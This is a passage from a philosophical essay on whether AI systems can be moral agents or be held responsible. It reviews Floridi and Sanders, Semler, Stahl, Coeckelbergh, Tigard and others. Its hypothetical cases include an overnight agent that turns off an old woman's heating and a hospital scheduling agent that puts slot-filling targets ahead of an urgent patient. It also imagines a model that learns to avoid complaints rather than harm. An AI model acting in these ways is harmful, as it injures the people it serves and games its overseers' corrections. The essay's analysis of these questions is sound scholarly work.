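The index is so far a proposal about what regulators should look at, and it contains no measurements. Czyszczoń describes his method as "strictly conceptual". He compares a few cases with the law, but he does not score actual systems or offer a formula for combining the three factors. He says that the thresholds for too much autonomy or too little predictability still need empirical work, and that large studies should test whether the factors predict gaps in accountability at all.

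The index's name could also mislead people about whose responsibility it grades. A bad score means that the people who build and run a system have more to do, because it is harder to control, not that the system is more responsible for what it does. The overnight agent might well rank high, since it is complex and acts unsupervised, and hardly anyone would have predicted that it would turn off the heating in January. A high rank would be a good reason to ask more of its developers, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agent had done wrong.

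### Whether hammers and humans belong on one scale

A scale that runs from a hammer to a human seems to assume that the two have different amounts of the same thing. Wandmacher (2016) rejects this assumption in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, arguing that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. Semler's account leads to the same objection. A thermostat has no intentions or moral concepts, so on her account nothing it does can be judged morally wrong, even slightly. Scoring the thermostat zero doesn't answer the objection, because we could also score a stone zero for generosity without learning anything about generous people.

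One reply is that agency must have developed gradually. Chai and Railton point out that it evolved from parts that were not agents, and that even the earliest agents had to solve problems of survival and reproduction. If so, there may well be an unbroken series from something like a sponge larva to a human being. But moral agency could still begin partway along it, as with the plank. Evolution also gives no reason to include hammers in the series, since agents did not descend from them.

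A more practical reply is that the scheme doesn't require machines to share a nature. Engineers can compare a lawnmower and a lorry by weight without claiming they are the same kind of machine, and they can compare a thermostat and an AI agent by how much each does without direction. Allen and colleagues meant the scheme to work this way. The reply succeeds for each axis separately, but it doesn't justify putting "full moral agency" in the top corner, which suggests that a machine would become a moral agent if it had enough autonomy and sensitivity. Defenders of the standard view would say that a machine without consciousness could score perfectly on both axes and still not be a moral agent. Moor avoids this problem by making consciousness part of what separates full agents from explicit ones, but his scheme then no longer ranks machines by a single property.

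### Whether anyone can write down moral sensitivity

Another objection to the sensitivity axis is that, according to some moral philosophers, knowing which features of a situation matter is a practical skill that no set of rules can capture. If the old woman writes that she doesn't want to be a bother, that may be a good reason to leave her in peace on an ordinary evening, but a reason to ring her at once on a freezing night. A rule could deal with this case, but there would always be others. If moral sensitivity can't be written down, designers could build it only for restricted domains, where a short list of considerations covers nearly everything that comes up. Wallach told Yale Scientific about a related difficulty. A machine first has to recognise that it is in a morally significant situation, then decide which information is relevant and whether it has enough.

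Moor answered the point about rules. If no algorithm tells us what to do in every situation, people must manage to act ethically in some other way, and he asked why a robot couldn't have a similar procedure. Like people, a robot could be competent without being perfect. He was more worried that computers lacked common sense, which he called probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. Even so, he thought robots might do well enough in a limited set of situations.

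An objection to writing rules has much less force against a system that learns from examples, as language models do. Their developers didn't have to list the rules of grammar for them to write fluently, or every morally relevant fact about cold houses for them to identify cold as a danger to an old woman. But a system may learn the wrong lesson from its examples. It may judge thousands of ordinary cases correctly because it has picked up on wording that usually goes with danger, and then miss a danger described in an unusual way. Its designers have no written rule to check for the mistake.

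The conclusion about restricted domains therefore still has some merit, though for a different reason, which is that narrow systems are easier to test. A hospital could test a system that answers one kind of question about consent on most of the cases it is likely to handle, but nobody could test an agent with access to a family's messages, bank account and boiler as thoroughly. The agent's sensitivity might be excellent across all of these, but that would be very difficult to confirm.

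### Combining the scores

Suppose researchers have somehow measured two machines on Wallach and Allen's axes. System A scores 0.9 on autonomy and 0.2 on ethical sensitivity, while System B scores 0.4 and 0.6. Which system ranks closer to full moral agency depends on the rule the researchers use to combine the scores.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
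| Weights of 0.4 for autonomy and 0.6 for sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.52 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |

With a weighted average, A ranks above B if the weight on autonomy is greater than 4/9 (about 0.44) and below B if it is smaller. The scores don't show whether the right weight is 0.40 or 0.50.

The sensitivity test may also show only that B is more sensitive than A, not how much more. In that case, scores of 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B would represent the same finding as 0.2 and 0.6. The new scores reverse two of the three rankings, so A comes first under all three rules. A leads by 0.70 to 0.55 with equal weights, by 0.66 to 0.58 with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and by 0.5 to 0.4 when each machine is ranked by its lower score.

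Dung's way of comparing profiles avoids both problems. One system has more agency overall if it scores at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one. Neither A nor B outranks the other, and relabelling the sensitivity scale makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. A third system with 0.9 on autonomy and 0.6 on sensitivity would outrank them both. The drawback is that many pairs have no overall ranking, though this seems right for A and B, since each is better at something the other does badly.

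Anyone who ranks machines has to say what the ranking is for. Taking the lower of the two scores makes sense if moral agency requires both autonomy and sensitivity, because no amount of autonomy then makes up for failing to notice that people can be hurt. An average would let a machine rank higher just by doing more things unsupervised. But the lower score would still be a poor guide to how closely people should watch a machine. Tolmeijer and colleagues quote the computer scientist Rosalind Picard's view that machines need more moral standards as they gain more freedom. On that view, supervision should depend on how far autonomy exceeds sensitivity. System A's autonomy is 0.7 higher than its sensitivity, while B's is 0.2 lower, so A needs closer supervision, even though B is closer to being a moral agent if the lower score is the right measure.

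## Proposals for a minimal moral agent

Philosophers disagree widely about the minimum requirements for moral agency, and ranking machines by autonomy or sensitivity doesn't show where those requirements are met. Under one well-known proposal, a heating control that learns from its mistakes would probably qualify as a moral agent, while under another, no AI system that existed in January 2025 did.

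### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, deliberately propose a minimal concept of moral agent that doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility. They start from the idea that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which we describe it, meaning the set of observable features we choose to consider. A collector might describe a car by its previous owners and where they kept it, while a mechanic might describe the same car by the state of its engine and bodywork. Both descriptions can be accurate even though they cover different features.

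At a given level of abstraction, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes, so that experience affects how it behaves.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board, and each colour of bead stands for a possible move. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. If it draws, the operator puts each of those beads back with one more of the same colour, and if it wins, with three more. Suppose a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, and Menace plays red.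 The chance that it plays red next time falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after a loss, but rises to 3/5 after a draw and 5/7 after a win. After enough games, Menace never loses.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on how much of this the observer can see.

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
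| The games, the beads and the operator's rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

One game is too short to reveal any learning. Menace improves over a series of games, so the rules behind its moves seem to change. But someone who can see the beads knows that the rules stay the same and only the number of beads changes.

Menace therefore stops being an agent once we know enough about how it works. This may suit modern software, since most users can't read the code. Oddly, it also means a company could turn its program into an agent by keeping the code secret. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, separates the user's view of a program from the designer's. It argues that, from the designer's view, a program that follows a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

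The overnight agent raises the same difficulty. A language model's learned parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so an engineer could say that the agent's rules never change. The daughter might see it keep notes on what saved money and behave differently the next night, and say that it had adapted. Both could be right at their own level of abstraction, but the family still wouldn't know whether a moral agent had turned off the old woman's heating.

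### A thermostat that does evil

On this account, an agent is a moral agent if it can act in a way that causes moral good or evil. Suppose an old woman has a thermostat that learns. It is interactive because it switches the boiler on when the room gets cold. It is autonomous because it turns the heating down at night on a timetable of its own. It is adaptive, at least to anyone who can't see its code, because it changes the timetable when people keep overriding it. These three properties make it an agent, and since it can harm the woman by leaving her home too cold, it is a moral agent on this account.

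Whether an agent is morally good or evil depends on a threshold. People choose something to measure and decide how high the measurement may go. For the thermostat, we might measure how far the living room falls below 18°C and allow a shortfall of two degrees. If the room never drops below 16°C, the thermostat is morally good. If it drops to 14°C on a single night, the thermostat is morally evil. People need ethical judgement to set the limit, but the thermostat doesn't have to understand its purpose.

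This threshold separates good agents from evil ones and doesn't specify how much capacity a moral agent needs. The account also doesn't allow for partial moral agents. Two thermostats may learn at different speeds, but at a given level of abstraction each is either an agent or not.

Floridi and Sanders accept that counting such things as moral agents is a drawback of their approach. They defend the approach by asking us to imagine watching two agents in a hospital through a camera. One kills a patient and the other cures her. Both respond to what happens, make their own decisions and improve their methods with experience. One is a human and the other is a machine, and they argue that if we can't tell which is which, we should accept that both are moral agents.

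But the same camera might not distinguish a nurse who gave a fatal dose on purpose from one who misread the label. That difference matters a great deal morally, so the lack of a visible difference on camera is weak evidence that there is no moral difference.

Floridi and Sanders would reply that the two nurses differ in responsibility, which is separate from moral agency. They call an agent "accountable" for a good or an evil if the agent is its source, and responsible only if the agent also has the right mental states. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid it. This use of "accountable" is almost the opposite of that of Watson and Shoemaker, who use it to mean open to blame or sanctions. Floridi and Sanders think it would be ridiculous to blame a program. People can repair, disconnect or delete it, but doing so doesn't punish it.

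They are right that moral criticism can come before responsibility, as it does with the grandson. But the grandson, unlike the thermostat, has some idea of what "wrong" means. If we should treat the thermostat much as we treat the river, it is hard to see what we add by calling it a moral agent rather than just a dangerous cause.

### What doing wrong requires

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) calls Floridi and Sanders's account and a similar one by John Sullins "highly revisionary" because both offer new, more inclusive criteria for moral agency. She agrees with Floridi and Sanders that a being could do wrong without being responsible for it. But she requires deontic moral agents to act intentionally and have moral concepts, and the thermostat does neither.

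Semler argues that the mental states behind an intentional action, such as beliefs and desires, need not be conscious. A traveller can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything, and still rely on the belief when she packs her passport for Zurich. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Semler adds that none of the most popular theories of belief seems to require consciousness. An agent does need information to be available to its memory and reasoning, but a machine could meet this requirement without having any experiences.

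A defender of the standard view could object that the traveller and the teacher are both conscious. Perhaps an unfelt belief counts as a belief only because its holder could bring it to mind. The examples show that a single belief can exist without any feeling, but not that a being with no feelings could have beliefs. Semler's appeal to theories of belief is a better argument, though it works only if those theories are right about such a being.

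To have a concept, an agent must be able to use it accurately and combine it with others. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Having moral concepts plausibly also requires the ability to tell moral rules, such as a rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as a rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Language models can draw this distinction in words, but Semler doesn't think correct usage alone is enough.

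Her second type, the responsible moral agent, also needs responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Responsiveness is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Moral understanding means knowing why an act is morally significant and how different moral reasons are connected.

Semler illustrates the difference with Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery, but protects him instead. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to the reasons that make his act right, even though he thinks it is wrong. Semler accepts this, but argues that Huck's moral understanding isn't developed enough for him to deserve moral praise. That seems harsh, because plenty of decent adults would struggle to explain why their kindest acts were right, and few people would refuse to praise them for those acts. Semler can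 reply that adults need only have the capacity for moral understanding, not use it every time they act.

The overnight agent may have the opposite problem to Huck's. It could explain clearly why cold rooms are dangerous for old people and then switch off the boiler anyway. Even if the explanation showed real moral understanding, the agent would not be responsive to the reasons it had explained.

### Whether doing wrong is a separate capacity

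A critic might say that deontic moral agency is just a low degree of responsible moral agency. The grandson would then be partly responsible for turning off the heating, as most people would say anyway, and there would be no need for a second type of moral agent. Semler replies that there can still be two types even though the capacities vary and the boundaries are vague. She also relies on the case of the person who steals a colleague's dog under threat.

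The critic can point out that the dog thief is a responsible adult with an excuse. Perhaps only beings that are generally responsible can do wrong, even if an excuse removes their responsibility on a particular occasion. Semler finds this implausible because a less sophisticated capacity would then require a more sophisticated one, even when the agent is not using the latter.

However, this assumes that the capacity to do wrong is the less sophisticated of the two. The critic could say that doing wrong means breaking a demand that others are entitled to make, and that nobody is entitled to make moral demands of a being that can't answer for itself. Smith's theory, on which all moral responsibility is answerability, suggests something like this. Semler needs an independent reason to think that wrongness doesn't depend on such demands.

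Semler and the critic also disagree less than it first appears, because by "responsible" Semler means accountable in Watson's and Shoemaker's sense. She allows that deontic moral agents might have weaker kinds of responsibility, such as attributability or answerability, so she can agree that the grandson has some of these. They still disagree about whether he has a little accountability or none.

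Other critics might say that deontic moral agency isn't moral agency. On their view, adults who tell a child that punching a classmate was wrong may only be training her. Semler replies that people also say this kind of thing about children they will never meet, and about adults whose impairments mean that criticism won't improve them. This is good evidence that people mean what they say, but they can sincerely misapply the word "wrong". The argument is most persuasive to someone who already thinks that a seven-year-old who deliberately leaves his grandmother in the cold has done something wrong, and it is hard to think otherwise.

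People also make value judgements where there is no agent to do wrong. A world of a million happy people is better than a world of a million unhappy ones, whether or not anybody created either. Semler says this judgement is about how good the worlds are, while "wrong" applies to actions. Similarly, the old woman's cold night was bad, but it wasn't wrong of the thermostat to cause it. Floridi and Sanders's use of "evil" blurs the difference between a bad outcome and a wrong action.

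Semler's distinction implies that making a machine a deontic moral agent but not a responsible one could create a responsibility gap instead of filling one. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe takes some money, the manager has done wrong by giving it the job. The giraffe hasn't done wrong, so we needn't look for someone who is responsible for its wrongdoing. But a machine that was a deontic moral agent without being a responsible one could commit a wrong for which nobody was responsible.

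### Verdicts on language models

Semler concluded in her January 2025 thesis that language models and reinforcement learning systems (which learn by trial and error from rewards) were neither deontic nor responsible moral agents. She argued that they had no mental states on either representationalist theories, where having a belief means having the right kind of internal representation, or interpretivist theories, where it is enough to behave in a pattern that can be understood in terms of beliefs. She also found that the systems had only minimal moral competence and lacked moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

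The interpretivist part of this verdict is the most likely to need revising, because it depends on how systems behave. An agent that pursues a goal consistently through a whole night's work fits the pattern of having beliefs and intentions better than a chatbot that contradicts itself within a page. More consistent behaviour would do much less to persuade a representationalist, since the right internal representations might still be missing.

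Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems are moral agents. They think these systems aren't even basic agents, although bacteria are. They borrow Floridi and Sanders's three criteria but make them much stricter by requiring an agent to pursue its own goals. A bacterium looks for food to survive, while an AI system works towards objectives that people have set for it. Floridi and Sanders deliberately left goals out of their criteria, so the two papers reach opposite conclusions using criteria with the same names.

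Formosa and colleagues leave open the possibility of a future machine with limited moral agency and no consciousness. It would combine learning from examples with explicit ethical principles, and it would have to weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new situations, so a toaster that deliberated about whether to warn its owner of a burn would be too limited. But they waver over whether the machine would really deliberate or only appear to. If appearing to deliberate is enough, some current language models may already come close to qualifying. Otherwise, Formosa and colleagues need to explain why this combination of learning and rules would produce real deliberation.

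Formosa and colleagues suggest that such a machine would be a moral agent without being a moral patient, and say that Floridi and Sanders call this idea "utterly unrealistic". But Floridi uses that phrase for the more extreme idea that no moral agent is a moral patient. He thinks an agent that nobody could wrong is only slightly more plausible, since it would have to be something like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but can't be affected by it. The two sides disagree partly because they define "moral patient" differently. Floridi and Sanders include anything that can receive good or evil, whereas Formosa and colleagues include only beings that can consciously register whether their interests are being met. A machine with no experiences would be a moral patient under the first definition, because people can damage it, but not under the second.

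Porter (2024) is much more generous, concluding in *Moral Agency in Silico* that language models already have some degree of moral agency and free will. Porter relies on compatibilism, the view that an agent can be free even if earlier causes determine everything it does, so long as it acts on its own reasons and values. Porter turned off the randomness in the models' word choice to keep chance out of the results, then gave them moral dilemmas, adding personal relationships and social pressures along the way. Porter reports that the models deliberated rationally and changed their decisions in response to new information or inconsistencies.

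The hypothesis would have failed if the models' decisions had stayed the same whatever Porter added. But a model that abandons a sound moral judgement because of social pressure could count as responsive to reasons on this test, and one that rightly keeps its judgement could fail. To show responsiveness to moral reasons, a test would have to include both changes that ought to affect the decision and changes that ought not to.

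Porter also looks for cognitive dissonance in models that Porter says lack consciousness. Cognitive dissonance is defined partly as psychological discomfort, and it is unclear how a model without consciousness could feel uncomfortable. If detecting an inconsistency is enough, then accounting software has cognitive dissonance whenever it detects that two totals don't match.

Porter credits Floridi's later work with the idea that agency is a spectrum, with varying degrees of autonomy and moral responsibility. The 2004 article offers little support for this. At each level of abstraction, a system either meets its criteria or does not, and a program can be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does. Someone who accepted the article could therefore call a language model a moral agent and still deny that it bears any blame.

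## Treating machines as responsible because it is useful

Arguments about whether machines have beliefs or moral understanding may go on for decades, and machines will harm people in the meantime. Some writers therefore set these arguments aside and ask what people would gain by holding a machine responsible. Behdadi and Munthe also want the debate to turn to such practical questions, but the writers in this section go further and think that a good enough practical reason can justify treating a machine as responsible, whatever it is like inside.

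Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to book scans. A doctor refers a man of 58 with bleeding and weight loss, and marks the letter urgent. Managers have told the agent to reduce the number of empty slots, and the man has missed two appointments in the past year, so the agent gives his slot to someone else and books him in four months later. He missed those appointments because the hospital had his old address. The scan shows a cancer that surgeons could have removed if it had been found in the first month. The software company, the managers and the clerk who never updated the address all contributed to the delay, but none of them decided that he should wait.

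### Responsibility as a practice with aims

Stahl (2006), in *Responsible computers?*, treats responsibility as something people ascribe to one another to make society work better, usually through punishments and rewards. He thinks the main benefit of punishment is deterrence. Stahl suggests that the usual conditions for responsibility, such as knowledge and freedom, matter because ascribing responsibility wouldn't achieve its purpose without them. For example, a threat can't deter someone who doesn't understand it. If ascribing responsibility to something that fails the conditions would do good, we would have a reason to do so.

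Stahl accepts that computers do not meet the conditions for responsibility, since he thinks they have no intentions, freedom or fear. He also recognises that it would be a fallacy to conclude that computers are responsible because it would be good if they were. He therefore proposes the term "quasi-responsibility" for linking a computer to a harm so that sanctions can follow, without claiming that the computer is an agent. His example is the planning software that a multinational company runs on. People can lose their jobs because of the software, and so many people have worked on it that nobody can trace its decisions to individuals. If people held the software quasi-responsible, they might blame it and stop using it, or a court might impose a ban, which Stahl compares to a death sentence.

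The hospital could likewise hold the scheduling agent quasi-responsible and take it out of service the same afternoon, before working out how much the company, the managers and the clerk each contributed. Acting that quickly would be valuable, but the hospital could do so without calling the agent quasi-responsible, just as hospitals already withdraw a suspect batch of medicine before anyone knows who was at fault.

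Deterrence is also a problem for Stahl, because a computer without fear can't be deterred. He accepts that the sanctions would eventually fall on people like users, developers and shareholders. Quasi-responsibility therefore seems to put pressure on those people indirectly. Stahl insists that it should not excuse them, but he leaves open how to divide responsibility between them and the computer, the question that made the case difficult to begin with.

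Holding someone responsible may have uses beyond deterrence. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, surveys theories in which blame serves to teach people to notice moral reasons, to protest how someone has acted, or to adjust a damaged relationship. She groups these functions under two main aims: getting people to behave responsibly and so do less harm, and repairing harm afterwards.

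The agent can do little to repair the harm. The man needs someone to apologise, explain what happened and check on him afterwards. Gogoshin describes a proposal by Kiener that people involved in developing or using an AI system should take on such duties when it causes harm. A hospital manager could do all of this the next morning. The agent could write a well-worded apology, but it would be worth little unless someone at the hospital took responsibility for what it said.

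### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009) argues in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* that people already go by appearances when they hold one another responsible. We blame a neighbour for noise without first checking that he has a mind, and even a court can only reconstruct what a defendant was thinking. He uses the terms "virtual moral agency" and "virtual responsibility" for the agency and responsibility we ascribe to others because of how they appear to us. On this view, we are justified in holding a robot virtually responsible to the extent that it appears free, rational and aware of what it is doing. Virtual responsibility therefore comes in degrees, which depend on how human the machine seems rather than on what it can do.

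In 2009, Coeckelbergh thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent. Until one did, he said, people should blame users and designers, who would have to show that they were not responsible. Today, whether the scheduling agent appears to be a moral agent might depend on how the company presents it. It would seem much more like one if it had a name and a warm voice and told the man how sorry it was for not reading his letter more carefully than if it only produced a list of dates. Both versions could run on the same model and make the same mistake, but only the apologetic one would be a good candidate for virtual responsibility.

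If a machine's responsibility depends on how it appears, a company could make its product more responsible just by making it more polite. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that designers can give machines whatever "mask" they like. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) also describes human-likeness as a design decision and points out that developers have commercial reasons to increase it. Assigning blame by appearance would give them another reason, because an agent that seemed sorry might absorb anger that would otherwise be directed at the company.

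The comparison with courts doesn't solve this problem. A court uses appearances as evidence of what someone knew or intended, and it should revise its finding if a recording shows that the defendant was asleep at the time. Coeckelbergh says that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, and it is hard to see what could make one more adequate except being closer to what happened.

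Virtual responsibility would require only virtual blame and punishment, in which the machine appears to suffer. A show of remorse from the scheduling agent might satisfy the man's family without hurting anyone. But Coeckelbergh doubts that satisfying a desire for revenge is a benefit, and worries that such performances would make society less humane.

### Taking responsibility apart

People can apply some of their responsibility practices to a machine without applying all of them. Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) draws on Watson's and Shoemaker's work to show how people might hold machines responsible. Tigard relies less than Coeckelbergh on how a machine appears and more on the attitudes and interactions of the people around it. We can ask how well each of Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility fits the scheduling agent.

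Attributability fits the agent poorly. The agent may have a stable tendency to give low priority to patients who miss appointments, but for Shoemaker a character consists of cares and commitments, which a tendency need not involve. Answerability fits better, at least as a practice. Staff can ask the agent why it moved the man, then check its answer by deleting the missed appointments from a copy of his record and seeing whether he now gets the early slot. This is useful even if the agent doesn't grasp reasons in the way Shoemaker requires.

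Accountability is harder to defend, since there is little evidence that the agent can take the man seriously as a person. Tigard still thinks that sanctions on machines can make sense, and notes that people fine companies even though a company is unlikely to respond as a person should. He warns that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than humans. He admits that his ways of holding machines responsible fall short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to one another.

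Leibo and colleagues similarly break personhood into a bundle of obligations that the person and society owe each other. A community can put together a different bundle for each kind of entity, depending on the problem it wants to solve. For example, it could make an AI agent open to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let the agent make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues want to hold AI agents responsible when they keep running after their owners have died or disappeared. Their main precedent is maritime law. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. Nobody has to believe that the ship has a mind. This is a good argument for dealing with an AI agent directly when there is nobody else to pursue. It is much weaker in the hospital case, because the hospital and the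 software company are both easy to find.

Leibo and colleagues also argue that whether an AI system can form intentions makes no difference to its accountability, because nothing practical depends on the answer. In the hospital, however, the right fix depends on why the agent acted as it did. If it misread the doctor's letter, a clearer form might solve the problem. If it understood the letter but gave priority to filling slots, it might find another way to avoid unreliable patients once staff stop it from counting missed appointments. Some people would refuse to call this a difference in intention, but it is a difference inside the machine that anyone trying to protect the next patient needs to know about.

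### Whether sanctions are more than maintenance

According to Leibo and colleagues, sanctions on an AI agent can deter, satisfy people's desire for justice, remove a faulty system from use and reform its behaviour. Ordinary maintenance can achieve the last two. A mechanic who replaces a worn brake makes the car behave better but doesn't hold the brake responsible. Holding someone responsible also involves giving them a reason to act differently, and it depends on whether they did wrong.

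The hospital's mildest response would be to correct the agent. A member of staff could tell it, much as she would tell a new clerk, that the man missed his appointments because of the hospital's mistake, and that the agent should have checked before holding them against him. This is more than maintenance if the agent can take her point as a reason. She could test this by seeing whether it now also protects the slot of a woman who missed appointments because the hospital forgot to book her an interpreter. If it makes an exception only for wrong addresses, she has just added a rule. If it keeps no memory from one day to the next, she will have to repeat the correction daily.

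Retraining would change the model more deeply, typically by rewarding good decisions and penalising bad ones. Some of the theories that Gogoshin surveys describe human blame as a kind of moral training, in which other people's reactions make us more sensitive to moral reasons. If they are right, retraining might also be more than maintenance. But Gogoshin objects that people may learn to avoid blame rather than harm, like drivers who keep to the speed limit only to avoid a fine. Similarly, if developers penalised a model whenever a patient complained, it might learn to give the late slots to patients who never complain.

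Retraining also depends little on who did what. The company would change every copy of the model, including copies in other hospitals that had never delayed anyone. The company would be just as willing to retrain a model that had done nothing wrong but could do better.

Withdrawing the agent would protect patients whether or not the agent had done wrong, just as the hospital would close a lift that kept stopping between floors. Withdrawal would punish the agent only if it had something to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that giving AI systems property rights would make it possible to deter them. That could work for a system that acts to protect its property, but a scheduling agent has no obvious use for money.

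The company could also copy a withdrawn agent and sell it under a new name, as owners sometimes close a company to escape its debts and open another just like it. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving each agent a permanent registered identity so that sanctions would follow it. But on one version of their scheme, the authorities would cancel only the registration of the agent that caused the harm, and similar agents would keep operating. Sanctioning only the offender makes sense for people, who differ from one another, but identical copies of the scheduling agent would all have the same fault.

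Withdrawal could also end the inquiry too early. Gogoshin retells the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota, which in its early years sacked workers for assembly-line mistakes and then considered the problem solved. Workers hid small faults, which grew into large ones. Waller says quality improved greatly once the company began to value workers who reported mistakes and to look for causes in the system, and that air traffic control reduced its errors the same way. Other changes may have contributed to both improvements, but the hospital would face a similar risk. If managers scrapped the agent and looked no further, the old address would still be in the records, and a new agent or a human clerk could make the same mistake.

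A compulsory insurance fund would help the man most and affect the agent least. Leibo and colleagues borrow the idea from Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a separate fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be capital or insurance registered to an AI agent to cover harm it might cause. The man or his family could claim on it, but the money would normally come from the company or the hospital. Requiring the fund would not imply that the agent is responsible, just as the car insurance that many countries require does not imply that cars are responsible for crashes.

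Correction is therefore the response that most plausibly counts as more than maintenance, followed perhaps by retraining. Whether either does depends on whether the agent can respond to moral reasons, and these accounts were supposed to avoid such questions about its capacities.

### The wrong kind of reason

If nobody had told the clerk the man's new address, she wouldn't deserve blame, even if blaming her made every other clerk in the hospital more careful. Philosophers call this benefit the wrong kind of reason for blame. An offer of £1,000 to admire a bad painting is likewise a reason to try to admire it, but it doesn't make the painting any better. Blaming the scheduling agent because blame would be useful seems to be the same mistake. Tigard concedes part of this objection, noting that consequence-based accounts of punishment can describe blame poorly, because they don't fully explain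 our attitudes and may not distinguish wrongdoers from other people.

Stahl can reply that he never claimed the computer deserved anything, and Coeckelbergh can reply that he recommends only virtual blame. But these replies limit what their accounts can show about moral agency. Stahl says quasi-responsibility could also extend to other non-human things, including animals, and his argument would allow the hospital to hold a lift quasi-responsible if that helped. A machine's quasi-responsibility is therefore no evidence that it is even partly a moral agent.

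One could also reply that human blame is justified by its usefulness too, so machines are no exception. On Gogoshin's account, Daniel Dennett thinks we hold people responsible without looking too closely at how far they made themselves who they are, because this makes people behave better. But a practice can be useful as a whole and still have rules about who deserves blame. A hospital may discipline staff to make them more careful, yet forbid punishing a clerk for something she couldn't have known. To apply such rules fairly to the agent, managers would have to ask what it knew and what it was able to do, not just whether blaming it would be useful.

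Gogoshin instead assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame simply for what they have done, so she accepts that there will be responsibility gaps. But she thinks these gaps matter much less than people fear, because we can prevent and repair harm without that kind of blame. If she is right, the hospital would lose little by never blaming the agent. Her argument also gives us a reason to be wary of extending blame to machines. If blame often works badly on people, who can at least feel it, it seems odd to use it on systems that may feel nothing.

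### Whom the fiction protects

A company that sells scheduling agents would probably prefer that patients blame the agents. The worry that companies could shift blame to machines also arose in the European Union's debate about "electronic personality" for robots. Leibo and colleagues, all affiliated with Google DeepMind, see a danger in not holding agents responsible. They argue that owners may already escape liability by saying that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their agent did. If people could sue the agent, they would have something to claim against.

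When the owner is known, a simpler solution is to make the owner or manufacturer pay regardless of fault. Tigard mentions that Helen Nissenbaum proposed this kind of strict liability for computing in the 1990s. Strict liability would remove the owner's excuse without giving the agent legal status. Leibo and colleagues also assume that the companies supplying the underlying models are already properly accountable. That is a large assumption in the hospital case, where the model itself may be at fault.

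An insurance fund can remove a company's incentive to prevent harm if it also caps the company's liability. Suppose the scheduling agent has a one in ten chance each year of causing £5 million of harm, and the company could prevent this with a safety check costing £300,000 a year. Without the check, the harm averages £500,000 a year, so a company liable for all of it would save money by doing the check. If the company's liability stopped at a fund of £2 million, as it would under the Roman rule, its losses would average only £200,000 a year, and it would save money by skipping the check. When the harm occurred, patients would bear the other £3 million. A fund that paid patients quickly but left the company liable for the rest would preserve the company's incentive to do the check.

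Treating an agent as responsible is least likely to shield anyone when its owner really can't be found. A court could then seize the agent's money and shut it down without letting a person or company off. But this would give firms a reason to hide their ownership of agents, so a law that allowed it would need to penalise anyone who did.

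## Children, impaired adults and psychopaths as precedents

Families and courts have long dealt with people who have some of the capacities of a moral agent but lack others. Their methods might apply to machines, although some rely on facts about humans that may not be true of an AI agent.

### Minimum ages

No criminal court in Britain would try the seven-year-old grandson for switching off his grandmother's heating, because the minimum age of criminal responsibility is 10 in England and Wales and 12 in Scotland. Germany sets it at 14, the most common minimum age worldwide according to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 24* (2019). The committee urges every country to set it at 14 or higher.

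Children can do wrong before they reach these ages. In law, a child below the minimum age lacks the capacity to commit a crime, but the grandson's parents can still rightly tell him that he did something wrong. Only some of the committee's reasons for a higher age concern blame. It cites evidence that children of 12 and 13 are still developing abstract reasoning, and infers that they are unlikely to understand the impact of their actions. It adds that they are unlikely to follow a trial, and that contact with the criminal justice system harms children. A 13-year-old in Germany who knew exactly what the cold could do to his grandmother would still be too young to prosecute.

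English common law once had two age limits for criminal responsibility. Courts could not convict a child under seven of any crime. From seven until 14, a child was presumed unable to form a guilty intent unless the prosecution proved that he knew his act was seriously wrong and not just naughty. Parliament later raised the lower limit to 10 and abolished the presumption in 1998.

Several countries still have a system like this, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants them to replace it with a single age. The Committee sees some merit in assessing each child individually, but has found that this leaves a lot to the court's discretion and leads to discrimination. Causing more serious harm doesn't mean a child understands more, and the Committee also objects to lowering the age for serious offences, a practice it attributes to public pressure.

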